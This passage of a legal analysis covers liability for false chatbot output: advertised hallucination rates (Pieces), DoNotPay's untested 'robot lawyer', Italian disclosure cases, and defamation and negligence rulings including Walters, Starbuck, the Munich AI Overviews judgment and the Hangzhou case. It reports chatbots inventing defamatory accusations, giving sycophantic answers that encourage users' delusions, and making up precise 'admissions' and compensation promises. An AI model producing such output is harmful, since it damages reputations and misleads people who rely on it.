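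Even so, a patient who knows that chatbots are sometimes wrong has no particular reason to doubt a clinic chatbot's plain "yes" about a doctor's qualifications, which the clinic ought to know. The argument from general awareness would be stronger if the patient had asked about something outside the clinic's knowledge, such as a rival's prices.

### Advertised error rates: Pieces Technologies

A company can also deceive customers about how often its system is wrong. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

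According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, so a hospital could not tell from the two names whether Pieces had measured one thing or two.

The hospital can also learn little from the number unless it knows what Pieces was counting. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 errors. If the rate were instead per statement, and the average summary contained 20 statements, there would be 1,080 errors.

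Such a low rate is also hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe errors in a random sample of summaries, they would need a sample of about 300,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. With a smaller sample, they could too easily have missed the errors by chance.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The Attorney General's press release went further and said an investigation had found deceptive claims, but no court examined the evidence. Pieces settled by giving the state a formal promise, called an "assurance of voluntary compliance", and paid no money. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stood by its hallucination rate and thought the press release misrepresented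 the agreement.

The settlement defines a hallucination as generative AI output that is "incorrect or misleading". This is broader than the usual technical meaning. If a nurse enters the wrong dose in a patient's record and the system copies it into the summary, the output is incorrect, but most engineers would not call it a hallucination because it matches the source. A company can therefore report a much lower hallucination rate by choosing a narrower definition, even if its summaries have not improved.

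The main remedy in Pieces' agreement with Texas, as described in Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, requires the company to disclose clearly in its advertising how it defines its metrics. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks. It sets no maximum error rate. A hospital will know what Pieces counts, but it can compare two products only if their suppliers count the same thing.

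When a company uses the word "hallucination" in an advertisement, whether the advertisement is deceptive can depend on what buyers think the word means, even though this settlement did not make "hallucination" a legal category.

### Claims without evidence: DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service produced legal documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer. According to the complaint, the company also had not employed lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of the service's legal features.

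An FTC order finalized in January 2025 requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of those features. It also bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service can replace a professional. According to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the order doesn't establish that they were true.

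This approach is convenient for a regulator. The FTC can show that a company had no basis for its claim mainly by using the company's own records, or their absence. It does not have to find a customer who lost a case because of a false answer. To show that the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the FTC would have to test it on many legal problems and have lawyers judge the answers.

A company could respond by testing its product or making more modest claims. It could also stop publishing error rates to avoid being accused of misstating them. Hospitals and other buyers would then know even less. Rules against false advertising can't prevent this on their own, but a regulator can also treat withholding information as misleading if consumers need it.

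### Silence about errors: the Italian cases

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, has taken this approach in three cases. PYMNTS reports that it opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. Three months later, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, it opened another into NOVA AI, which gives users access to other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The third case concerned the French developer Mistral.

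Italy's antitrust authority suspected that the companies had failed to tell users clearly about hallucinations, which ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* describes as inaccurate, misleading or entirely fabricated responses. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, the authority was concerned that without this information users could not make an informed choice about whether to use the services, particularly for questions about health, finance and law. The authority did not have to show that any particular answer had misled anyone.

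DeepSeek replied that hallucinations are an unavoidable problem for the whole industry, because nobody has found a way to eliminate them. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek also pointed to the quality of its training data and its use of retrieval, which lets a model consult documents before it answers. These arguments could be a serious defence in a negligence case. They are much less useful against a complaint about missing warnings, because if errors are certain to occur however careful the developer is, users have more need to know about them.

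All three cases ended without a finding that the companies had broken the law. The DeepSeek case closed in January 2026, and on 30 April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) summarized what the companies had promised. The companies have added permanent notices in Italian below the chat window, with links to further information. They also tell consumers before purchase or registration that answers may be unreliable and need checking.

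DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, while the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it only provides a single place to use several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. A customer might otherwise think that a service with access to several models checks one against another.

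If the companies do not carry out their promises within 120 days, the Italian Competition Authority can reopen the cases and impose fines, according to The Next Web. Apart from DeepSeek's investment, the promises only change what users read about the chatbots. The authority mentions no test of whether users see the new notices or check more answers because of them. The companies could test this by showing the notice to a random half of new users and comparing how often each half opens a source or asks the chatbot to verify an answer.

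The Italian cases are consistent with the Hamm judgment, because both reject the idea that consumers already know enough about AI errors. They may conflict over time, because as more chatbots carry a notice, another clinic could more plausibly argue that its customers knew about such errors. How much a notice should count against a customer depends on the label used for the false output.

### The attorneys general and the FTC's inquiry

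US authorities have also challenged chatbot developers over their products' behaviour, but have so far made no finding. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories, led by Pennsylvania's, sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* quotes their demand that the companies reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic output flatters users or agrees with them whatever they say.

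The attorneys general wanted more quality control and linked chatbot conversations to mental health crises, self-harm and violence, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025) reproduces their request that the companies commit to a long list of safeguards by 16 January 2026. They warned that the outputs might be breaking state laws and relied partly on media reports, according to Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025). A warning letter of this kind does not start a case, and the companies have had no hearing at which to answer it.

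The complaint also covers more than false output. According to Reuters, the attorneys general said that chatbots had "encouraged users' delusions". A chatbot can do this without making a false statement, for example by praising a user's plan to stop taking medication. Deception is a poor label for such a case if the user already held the false belief before the conversation. Many states also prohibit unfair practices, a category that doesn't require anyone to be deceived and may suit these complaints better.

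The FTC had already used stronger powers in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm, protect minors and use personal information. Unlike a letter, these orders require a response. But the FTC issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so they contain no allegation or finding that any of the seven companies deceived anyone.

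In a later case, lawyers can cite the Hamm judgment as a court's finding that a company broke the law, though an appeal could still overturn it. They can use the American and Italian settlements to show what regulators expect, but not to prove that Pieces, DoNotPay or DeepSeek deceived their customers.

### Ana's refund and the other customers

Suppose the pharmacy in part (a) is German. Ana sends a screenshot of the answer about her 400-euro medicine to a consumer association, which can then sue in its own name.

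The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that false information given to a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead. The case concerned a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer the wrong end date for his contract. The association could cite this ruling if the pharmacy objected that one answer to one customer is not a "practice", and it would not have to prove that the chatbot gave other customers the same answer. It would have to show that the answer could affect an average customer's decision, which is easy to show when the answer concerns a refund on a purchase of this size.

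The timing of Ana's question also matters much less. Her misrepresentation claim was weak if she had already paid, because the answer could not have induced the purchase. The German statute covers conduct before, during and after a sale, and deciding whether to keep or return a product is also a consumer decision. Somebody who believes the chatbot might post the medicine back to the pharmacy, pay the postage and miss a few doses.

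If the association wins, the court will order the pharmacy to stop telling customers that the medicine is refundable. German courts usually apply such an order to statements that mean the same thing, so the pharmacy could not comply just by having the chatbot reword the answer. It would have to add an instruction or a filter, or have the chatbot display the actual refund policy when customers ask about returns. This would benefit every later customer, whether or not they know about the case.

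Ana would not receive any of the 400 euros. To get any money herself, she would have to bring her own claim and prove that the pharmacy was at least careless and that the answer changed what she did.

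## Defamation: whether the company is the speaker

In part (c), the pharmacy's chatbot accused Dr Berg of fraud. Dr Berg never used the chatbot and bought nothing from the pharmacy, so the labels that protect customers are of little help. Defamation law protects reputation, so it gives a claim to the person a false statement describes, even if that person never saw the statement.

### What the injured person has to prove

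The Delaware judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation:

- The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would make people think worse of someone.
- The defendant published it to a third party.
- It refers to the claimant.
- The third party would understand that it is defamatory.
- It caused an injury.

A false accusation of fraud is nearly always defamatory, while a wrong birthday rarely is. Many American states presume that accusations of serious crime or professional misconduct cause harm.

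The required fault depends on the country and, in the United States, on who the claimant is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. These claimants must prove it with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. A private person can usually recover proven losses by showing negligence. Under Canadian common law, a publisher is liable even if it was not careless, unless a defence applies. In Germany, a claimant needs to show fault to get damages but not to get an injunction.

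Actual malice is hard to prove against a chatbot company because it concerns a person's state of mind. According to Adams, a claimant who sues an organization must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had the necessary knowledge. Those people are the reporter and the editor at a newspaper, but at a chatbot company probably nobody thought about the sentence before the model produced it. Claimants therefore look for employees who had already heard about the falsehood and did nothing.

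### Who publishes a sentence that nobody wrote?

In defamation law, a statement counts as published once one person other than its subject receives it, so a chatbot's answer in a private chat can qualify. A claimant who asks a chatbot about themselves has no case if nobody else sees the answer.

According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*, OpenAI argued in the first major American case that "there was no publication" and that AI-generated content "is probabilistic and not always factual". Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* interprets the second argument as suggesting that such output can never really be a factual assertion. That argument is unconvincing because readers see the sentence, not the probabilities behind it, and "The regulator struck off Dr Berg for fraud" means the same thing whether a journalist or a model produced it.

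The first argument depends on what the user asked for. If Ana asks for a short story in which Dr Berg defrauds patients, she has chosen the accusation herself, and the chatbot resembles a word processor. If she asks whether Dr Berg is a good doctor and the chatbot answers with the same accusation, it didn't come from her. It may have come from a website the chatbot consulted, but if no website contains it, the only remaining source is the companies behind the chatbot. A Munich court has reasoned similarly, while the main American rulings have left the question open.

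### The shields for hosts and search engines

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If Ana posts the story about Dr Berg on Facebook, Dr Berg can sue Ana but not Facebook, even if Facebook knows the story is false.

Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that description. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, discusses why section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that generative AI tools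 can make a social media platform a "creator" of unlawful content. That was an early ruling on the complaint alone, and it does not bind other courts.

The best counterargument comes from older cases about search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found his name in a Google result next to the words "indecency with a child". A list of court rulings on another website had placed his unrelated lawsuit directly after a case about that crime, and Google's preview ran the two together. The Sixth Circuit held that section 230 protected Google because the text came from the other website.

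A company could argue that an AI summary is just a longer preview. The argument is fairly good if the summary accurately repeats a false claim from a website, but poor if the model made the claim up, because then no other provider supplied it. Telling the court that the model "hallucinated" an accusation can therefore hurt a defendant, because it comes close to conceding that section 230 does not apply.

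European law protects hosts less than section 230 does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what its users store as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal, and it must act quickly once it does. German courts had developed a similar rule for search engines. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that a search engine cannot check the whole web in advance and that people could hardly use the internet without search engines. Like section 230, these rules are meant for text that somebody else wrote.

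### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters hosts radio programs about gun rights and speaks for the Second Amendment Foundation. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

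Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons. In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, she gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

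One reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" would not have taken it as a statement of actual facts. The lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's training data, OpenAI had repeatedly warned that output could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. She also relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

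It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed to Cason's decision. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison is apt because gossip can ruin a reputation even when it starts with a disclaimer. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers were enough on their own, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. Cason did not have to rely on the disclaimers alone, because Riehl had plenty of other reasons to doubt what the chatbot told him. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new neighbor may have no reason for doubt beyond the disclaimer.

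Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for its language model's errors "no matter the care it took". Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not try to rebut this testimony.

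As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice in any case. AEI, an American think tank, quotes Judge Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. A company can know that its model makes mistakes without knowing that a particular output will be wrong.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires. A claimant would have a much stronger case if a reader had believed the false output, and if the claimant had lost a contract and had complained to the company before suing. OpenAI's victory is therefore a poor guide to how such a case would end.

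### Starbuck v. Google: what earlier complaints can prove

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, had complained before going to court. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, after settling a similar case against Meta, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He says the statements are entirely invented, and Google did not argue that any were true.

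On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true, and in Delaware the case goes ahead if the claim could conceivably succeed. Federal courts are stricter and require the claim to be plausible.

Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not invoke section 230, and for the purposes of its motion it assumed that AI output "can be defamatory". Adams noted this assumption in a footnote and took no position on it. The ruling therefore does not decide whether Google is the speaker of what its chatbots write, and it does not find that Google acted with malice or harmed Starbuck.

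According to the complaint, Starbuck warned Google several times. In December 2023, he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck posted again that month, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter.

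Adams did not have the letters, so she did not know which falsehoods they named. She held that they might have identified the same statements, and that their recipients might have been able to correct the output. This could be the hardest part of the case to prove. If a letter complained only about invented assault allegations, Google would have learned little from it about a later story that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck would then have to argue that knowing about one set of falsehoods is enough to show malice about another. Cason's approach in Georgia, which focuses on the particular output, would make that difficult.

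Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams accepted both admissions as allegations, because rejecting them would have meant drawing inferences in Google's favour.

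That may be right under Delaware's rules, but the admissions are very weak evidence. A language model has no special access to information about its developer's motives, and unless Google connected it to usage records, it could not count the people who had received an answer. A model asked for a number might make up a precise seven-digit one, like the three birthdays it gave Kalai. Google's logs should show how many people received the statements, and if they contradict the chatbot, the admission is also false output.

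Google also relied on its warnings to users. Adams would not consider them yet, because neither side had put them in evidence and she could not tell which users had seen which warnings. She distinguished the Georgia ruling because Cason had decided that case after hearing evidence. She added that in Delaware a claimant does not have to prove that the reader believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief would therefore not have been decisive there.

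Before the ruling, Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google claimed Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate". If the evidence supports this, his case becomes much weaker, because answers he provoked and read himself reached nobody else. But Starbuck says two people approached him about output they had received from Google's AI, and his lawyer acknowledged that both would eventually have to be named and questioned.

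### The Munich judgment: Google's own words

LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, answered the question that the American judges avoided. Its judgment of 28 May 2026, case 26 O 869/26, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates at the top of its search results. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary brought the case. When somebody typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". According to UTS (2026), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, people who accepted the suggestion received a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams.

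The Overviews began with "Yes" and went on to describe subscription traps, changing company names and unanswered letters. They cited a law firm's article that was about other companies and never mentioned the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites and was therefore liable, at most, after notice of an obvious violation. The judges held that the Overviews were Google's own statements. Google's AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words, under headings that appeared in none of the sources, with advice on what readers should do. The Overviews also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, above all the connection with the other companies. Google had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

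The judges gave two reasons why search engines' protection from liability did not extend to AI Overviews. First, a search engine cannot easily check whether other people's websites are accurate, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on. Second, people can use the internet without AI Overviews, because the ordinary list of links already lets them search it.

A further reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation. If Google only had to react to obvious violations, a victim whose case required some investigation would have no remedy against anyone. This argument is strong when an Overview invents a claim, but weaker when it accurately repeats a false claim from a website, because then the victim can sue the website.

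Google also pointed out that readers could follow the links and check the summary. The judges replied that people remain responsible for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German law already treats newspaper headlines this way, because many people read only the front page. The judges thought an Overview was equally complete in itself. Like the Hamm judges, they added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone knew they had to check it.

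As in Hamm, the injunction did not require proof of fault. Google may not repeat most of the accusations, and each breach could cost it up to 250,000 euros. The Overviews had already changed by the time of the hearing, but Google had not promised, under penalty, not to repeat the accusations, and it could not rule out that they would reappear.

The publishers won only in part. They could not stop the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because working with one is not shameful and they had not shown that the claim was false. Google had to prove that the more damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The burden of proof can decide such cases, because it is often hard to prove that something never happened.

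The judges classified some of the accusations, such as "dubious business practices", as opinions, which German law protects generously. But they gave this protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express any person's conviction. Google is therefore held responsible as a speaker without having a speaker's full freedom of expression. That might be justified, since Google's interest in these sentences is mainly commercial, but an appeal court may want a fuller explanation.

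The judges also found that the result here would be the same even if Google had to check an Overview only after a complaint. The publishers had complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. An appeal court could uphold the injunction on the narrower ground that Google failed to compare its text with the sources after this complaint, without deciding what the result would have been if nobody had complained.

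The court ruled in fast-track proceedings for a provisional injunction and awarded no damages. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December.

The three rulings differ partly because the judges had different tasks:

| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
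| What the judge had to decide | Whether the evidence justified a trial | Whether the complaint could conceivably succeed | Whether to grant a provisional injunction |
| Whose statement it was | Left open | Left open | Google's |
| Earlier complaint | No request for a retraction | Posts on X and two letters | Letter, email and online form |
| Warnings or links | Helped OpenAI | Not yet in evidence | Did not help Google |
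| Fault | Not proved | Adequately alleged | Unnecessary |
| Result | OpenAI won | Case continues | Injunction, with an appeal announced |

### Cancelled contracts and repeated errors

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of real losses. It alleges that people read in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceiving customers. No such lawsuit existed, and according to the complaint none of the linked sources mentioned one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025, although the chief executive had explained that the story was false. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of the evidence of losses and because the company appears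 not to be a public figure. If he is right, the company may only have to prove negligence, at least for those losses.

So far the parties have mostly fought about which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in an accompanying letter. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June, when Wolf River was estimating its damages at $110 million to $210 million. A federal judge held in January 2026 that Google had missed the 30-day deadline, because the March letter had already shown how much was at stake. The case, *LTL LED v. Google*, returned to state court, which does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

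*Keene v. Google*, in a federal court in Chicago, concerns errors that continued after a complaint. The plaintiff, James Keene, is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and later as having murdered three women. He says that he complained several times and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error".

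Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed and treated as disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene, the plaintiff, counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. The ruling may be a better sign for claimants than *Starbuck*, because federal courts require more from a complaint than Delaware courts do.

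Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October with newer examples, which show how much may depend on what a company knew. An Overview of June 2026 again described him as serving life without parole, more than a year after he says he had reported that error. Others called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "drug-dealing kingpin", which he also denies. Google's knowledge of the first error is decent evidence of malice when that error recurs, but much weaker evidence for the new descriptions. If claimants must report each new falsehood to show that the company knew about it, they have to keep searching for their own names.

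In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports his claim that an AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender and that the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his concert because of it. The First Nation later apologized publicly. No court has tested these allegations, but if an Ontario court finds that Google published the statement, MacIsaac will not have to prove malice or carelessness. A well-known musician with the same evidence would have a much harder case in the United States, so who bears the loss may depend less on the label "defamation" than on which country's defamation law applies.

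### Should a company be liable before anyone complains?

In the 2023 article "Large Libel Models?", Volokh proposed two routes to liability. The first depends on notice: if a company learns that its model makes a particular false accusation against someone and does nothing reasonable to block it, the company publishes any repetition knowing that it is false. Even a public figure could win such a case. The second depends on design and is mainly for private people who can prove losses. They could argue that the company was negligent because it left out a practical safeguard, such as an automatic check that a quotation appears in a source. This argument resembles a design-defect claim in product liability law.

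The notice route is attractive to companies because they know when they have to act, but it does nothing about the first false answer. Wolf River would have lost its customer even if Google had corrected the Overview the next morning. People can also complain about true statements. A surgeon with a real fraud conviction might tell a chatbot company that the story is false, and a nervous company might suppress it rather than investigate. American courts have long held that a denial from the accused person does not by itself prove that a publisher knew the accusation was false.

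This problem is smaller for invented claims. A newspaper that receives a denial may have a confidential source whom it believes. A chatbot company can look for any source, and if it finds none, it has a good reason to remove the claim. The comparison the Munich judges expected of Google would cover most of that search. It would not help much where a website made the false claim first, but then the injured person can ask the website for a correction.

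Blocking is harder than checking because a filter that suppresses the words "life sentence" next to Keene's name would miss "will die in prison", while one that blocks every answer about him would also remove accurate information. Treating every rewording that gets past a filter as malice would be unreasonable, but a company that has never tried to add a filter has less of an excuse.

Cason was right to reject the argument that a developer is negligent simply because it knows its model produces falsehoods, since every developer knows this and would therefore be negligent all the time. A negligence claim based on design can instead identify a specific safeguard that the developer left out. Courts do not call carmakers negligent for selling cars, even though carmakers know that some will crash, but a carmaker can be negligent if it leaves out a cheap part that would have prevented a particular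 kind of crash. Walters never identified a comparable safeguard. Wolf River could try to, for example by arguing that Google should have checked whether any linked page mentioned a lawsuit before showing an Overview that described one.

Commentators also disagree about the standard of comparison. AEI thinks OpenAI's victory encourages other companies to work on reducing falsehoods. Goldman is less sure, because a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller competitors may not. A claimant could avoid this problem by comparing a product with what was technically feasible at a reasonable cost rather than with what other developers were doing.

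### Dr Berg's reputation

The claim that the regulator struck off Dr Berg for fraud is an assertion of fact and plainly defamatory, and Ana is the third party who read it. If she then ignored Dr Berg's advice about the medicine, that suggests she believed the claim, whereas Riehl did not believe the output he read.

In Germany, Dr Berg would have a good chance of an injunction. The pharmacy would have to prove that the accusation was true, and it would not matter how careful it had been. It could object that it did not build the model. The judges in the Munich case did not have to separate developer from deployer, because Google was both. They relied partly on Google's control over the algorithms, which points to the developer, and partly on its decision to offer the AI to users, which also describes what the pharmacy did. In the Hamm case, the court held a clinic responsible for a chatbot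 from an outside firm, and a court would probably treat the pharmacy the same way. It is less certain whether Dr Berg could also get an order against the developer.

Damages are harder to get. In Germany, Dr Berg would have to prove at least negligence. An English court would require proof of serious harm, which is difficult to show if Ana was the only reader and told nobody. In the United States, Dr Berg would probably count as a private person, so negligence could be enough. Section 230 would be unlikely to protect the pharmacy if the chatbot invented the story. But the only loss Dr Berg could prove might be one patient's business.

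Dr Berg may also never learn of the accusation, because it appeared in somebody else's private chat. If Ana passes on a screenshot, Dr Berg can send it to both companies with the regulator's confirmation that no such decision exists, and keep proof of the date. Neither company could then easily claim that it didn't know about the false accusation. As an individual, Dr Berg could also demand a correction under data protection law. The Munich publishers couldn't do this because they are companies.

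## Negligence: what reasonable care requires of a provider

In many countries Dr Berg would have to prove carelessness to get damages, and so would Ana if she wants the pharmacy to pay for her hospital stay. Negligence is the general legal label for careless harm. A claimant normally has to prove four things:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
- The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
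- The breach caused harm.
- The law compensates that kind of harm.

A false answer does not prove a breach. The clinic in Hamm lost regardless of how careful it had been, but in a negligence case it could win by proving that it had tested the chatbot sensibly before launch. The claimant therefore has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which Walters failed to do against OpenAI.

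### Foreseeable harm and purely financial loss

A company only has to guard against harm that a reasonable company in its position could have foreseen, but it can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and the explosion burned him. The workmen's employer was liable even though nobody could have predicted the explosion, because a burn from an unguarded lamp was foreseeable.

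A pharmacy can likewise foresee that customers will ask its chatbot about combining medicines, that some answers will be wrong and that somebody will follow a wrong one. Whether the harm is foreseeable therefore depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. A pharmacy can foresee that a patient will take a dangerous combination, but not that the chatbot will approve two particular tablets on a particular day, so defendants prefer the narrower description.

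A provider may not be liable even for foreseeable harm if the harm is purely financial. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. The owner recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut, because that loss did not come from damage to its property. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people. The worry is greater with a chatbot, which can give the same wrong tax advice to a million users.

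English law usually excludes purely financial loss from negligence claims, but it makes an exception where the defendant assumed responsibility for information, which is the basis of a claim for negligent misrepresentation. German law also usually excludes such loss, while French law has no general exclusion. Ana's lost refund would therefore be hard to recover in ordinary negligence in England or Germany. Her hospital stay involved physical injury, so she could claim for it and for the wages she lost as a result.

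### The Hangzhou case

In 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose Chinese chatbot about university admissions. A relative of his was taking the entrance exam, according to CFi.CN's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), a reprint of a Workers' Daily article on liability for hallucinations. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot invented a campus of a real university and repeated the claim when Liang objected. After he presented evidence, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

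Liang did so, but asked for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the promise was binding. The court dismissed his claim and published a summary of its reasons on 29 December 2025. Neither side appealed.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by two lawyers, sets out the judges' reasoning. On the promise, they held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration. They also found that it was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and that nothing suggested the company had programmed it to offer compensation. They added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because such output is uncertain and based on probabilities.

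The chatbot's lack of legal personality matters little. A vending machine has none either, yet its owner is bound by its sales because the owner set it up to make them. It matters more that the company had not set up its chatbot to promise anything. A retailer that instructs its chatbot to offer discounts would be in a much weaker position.

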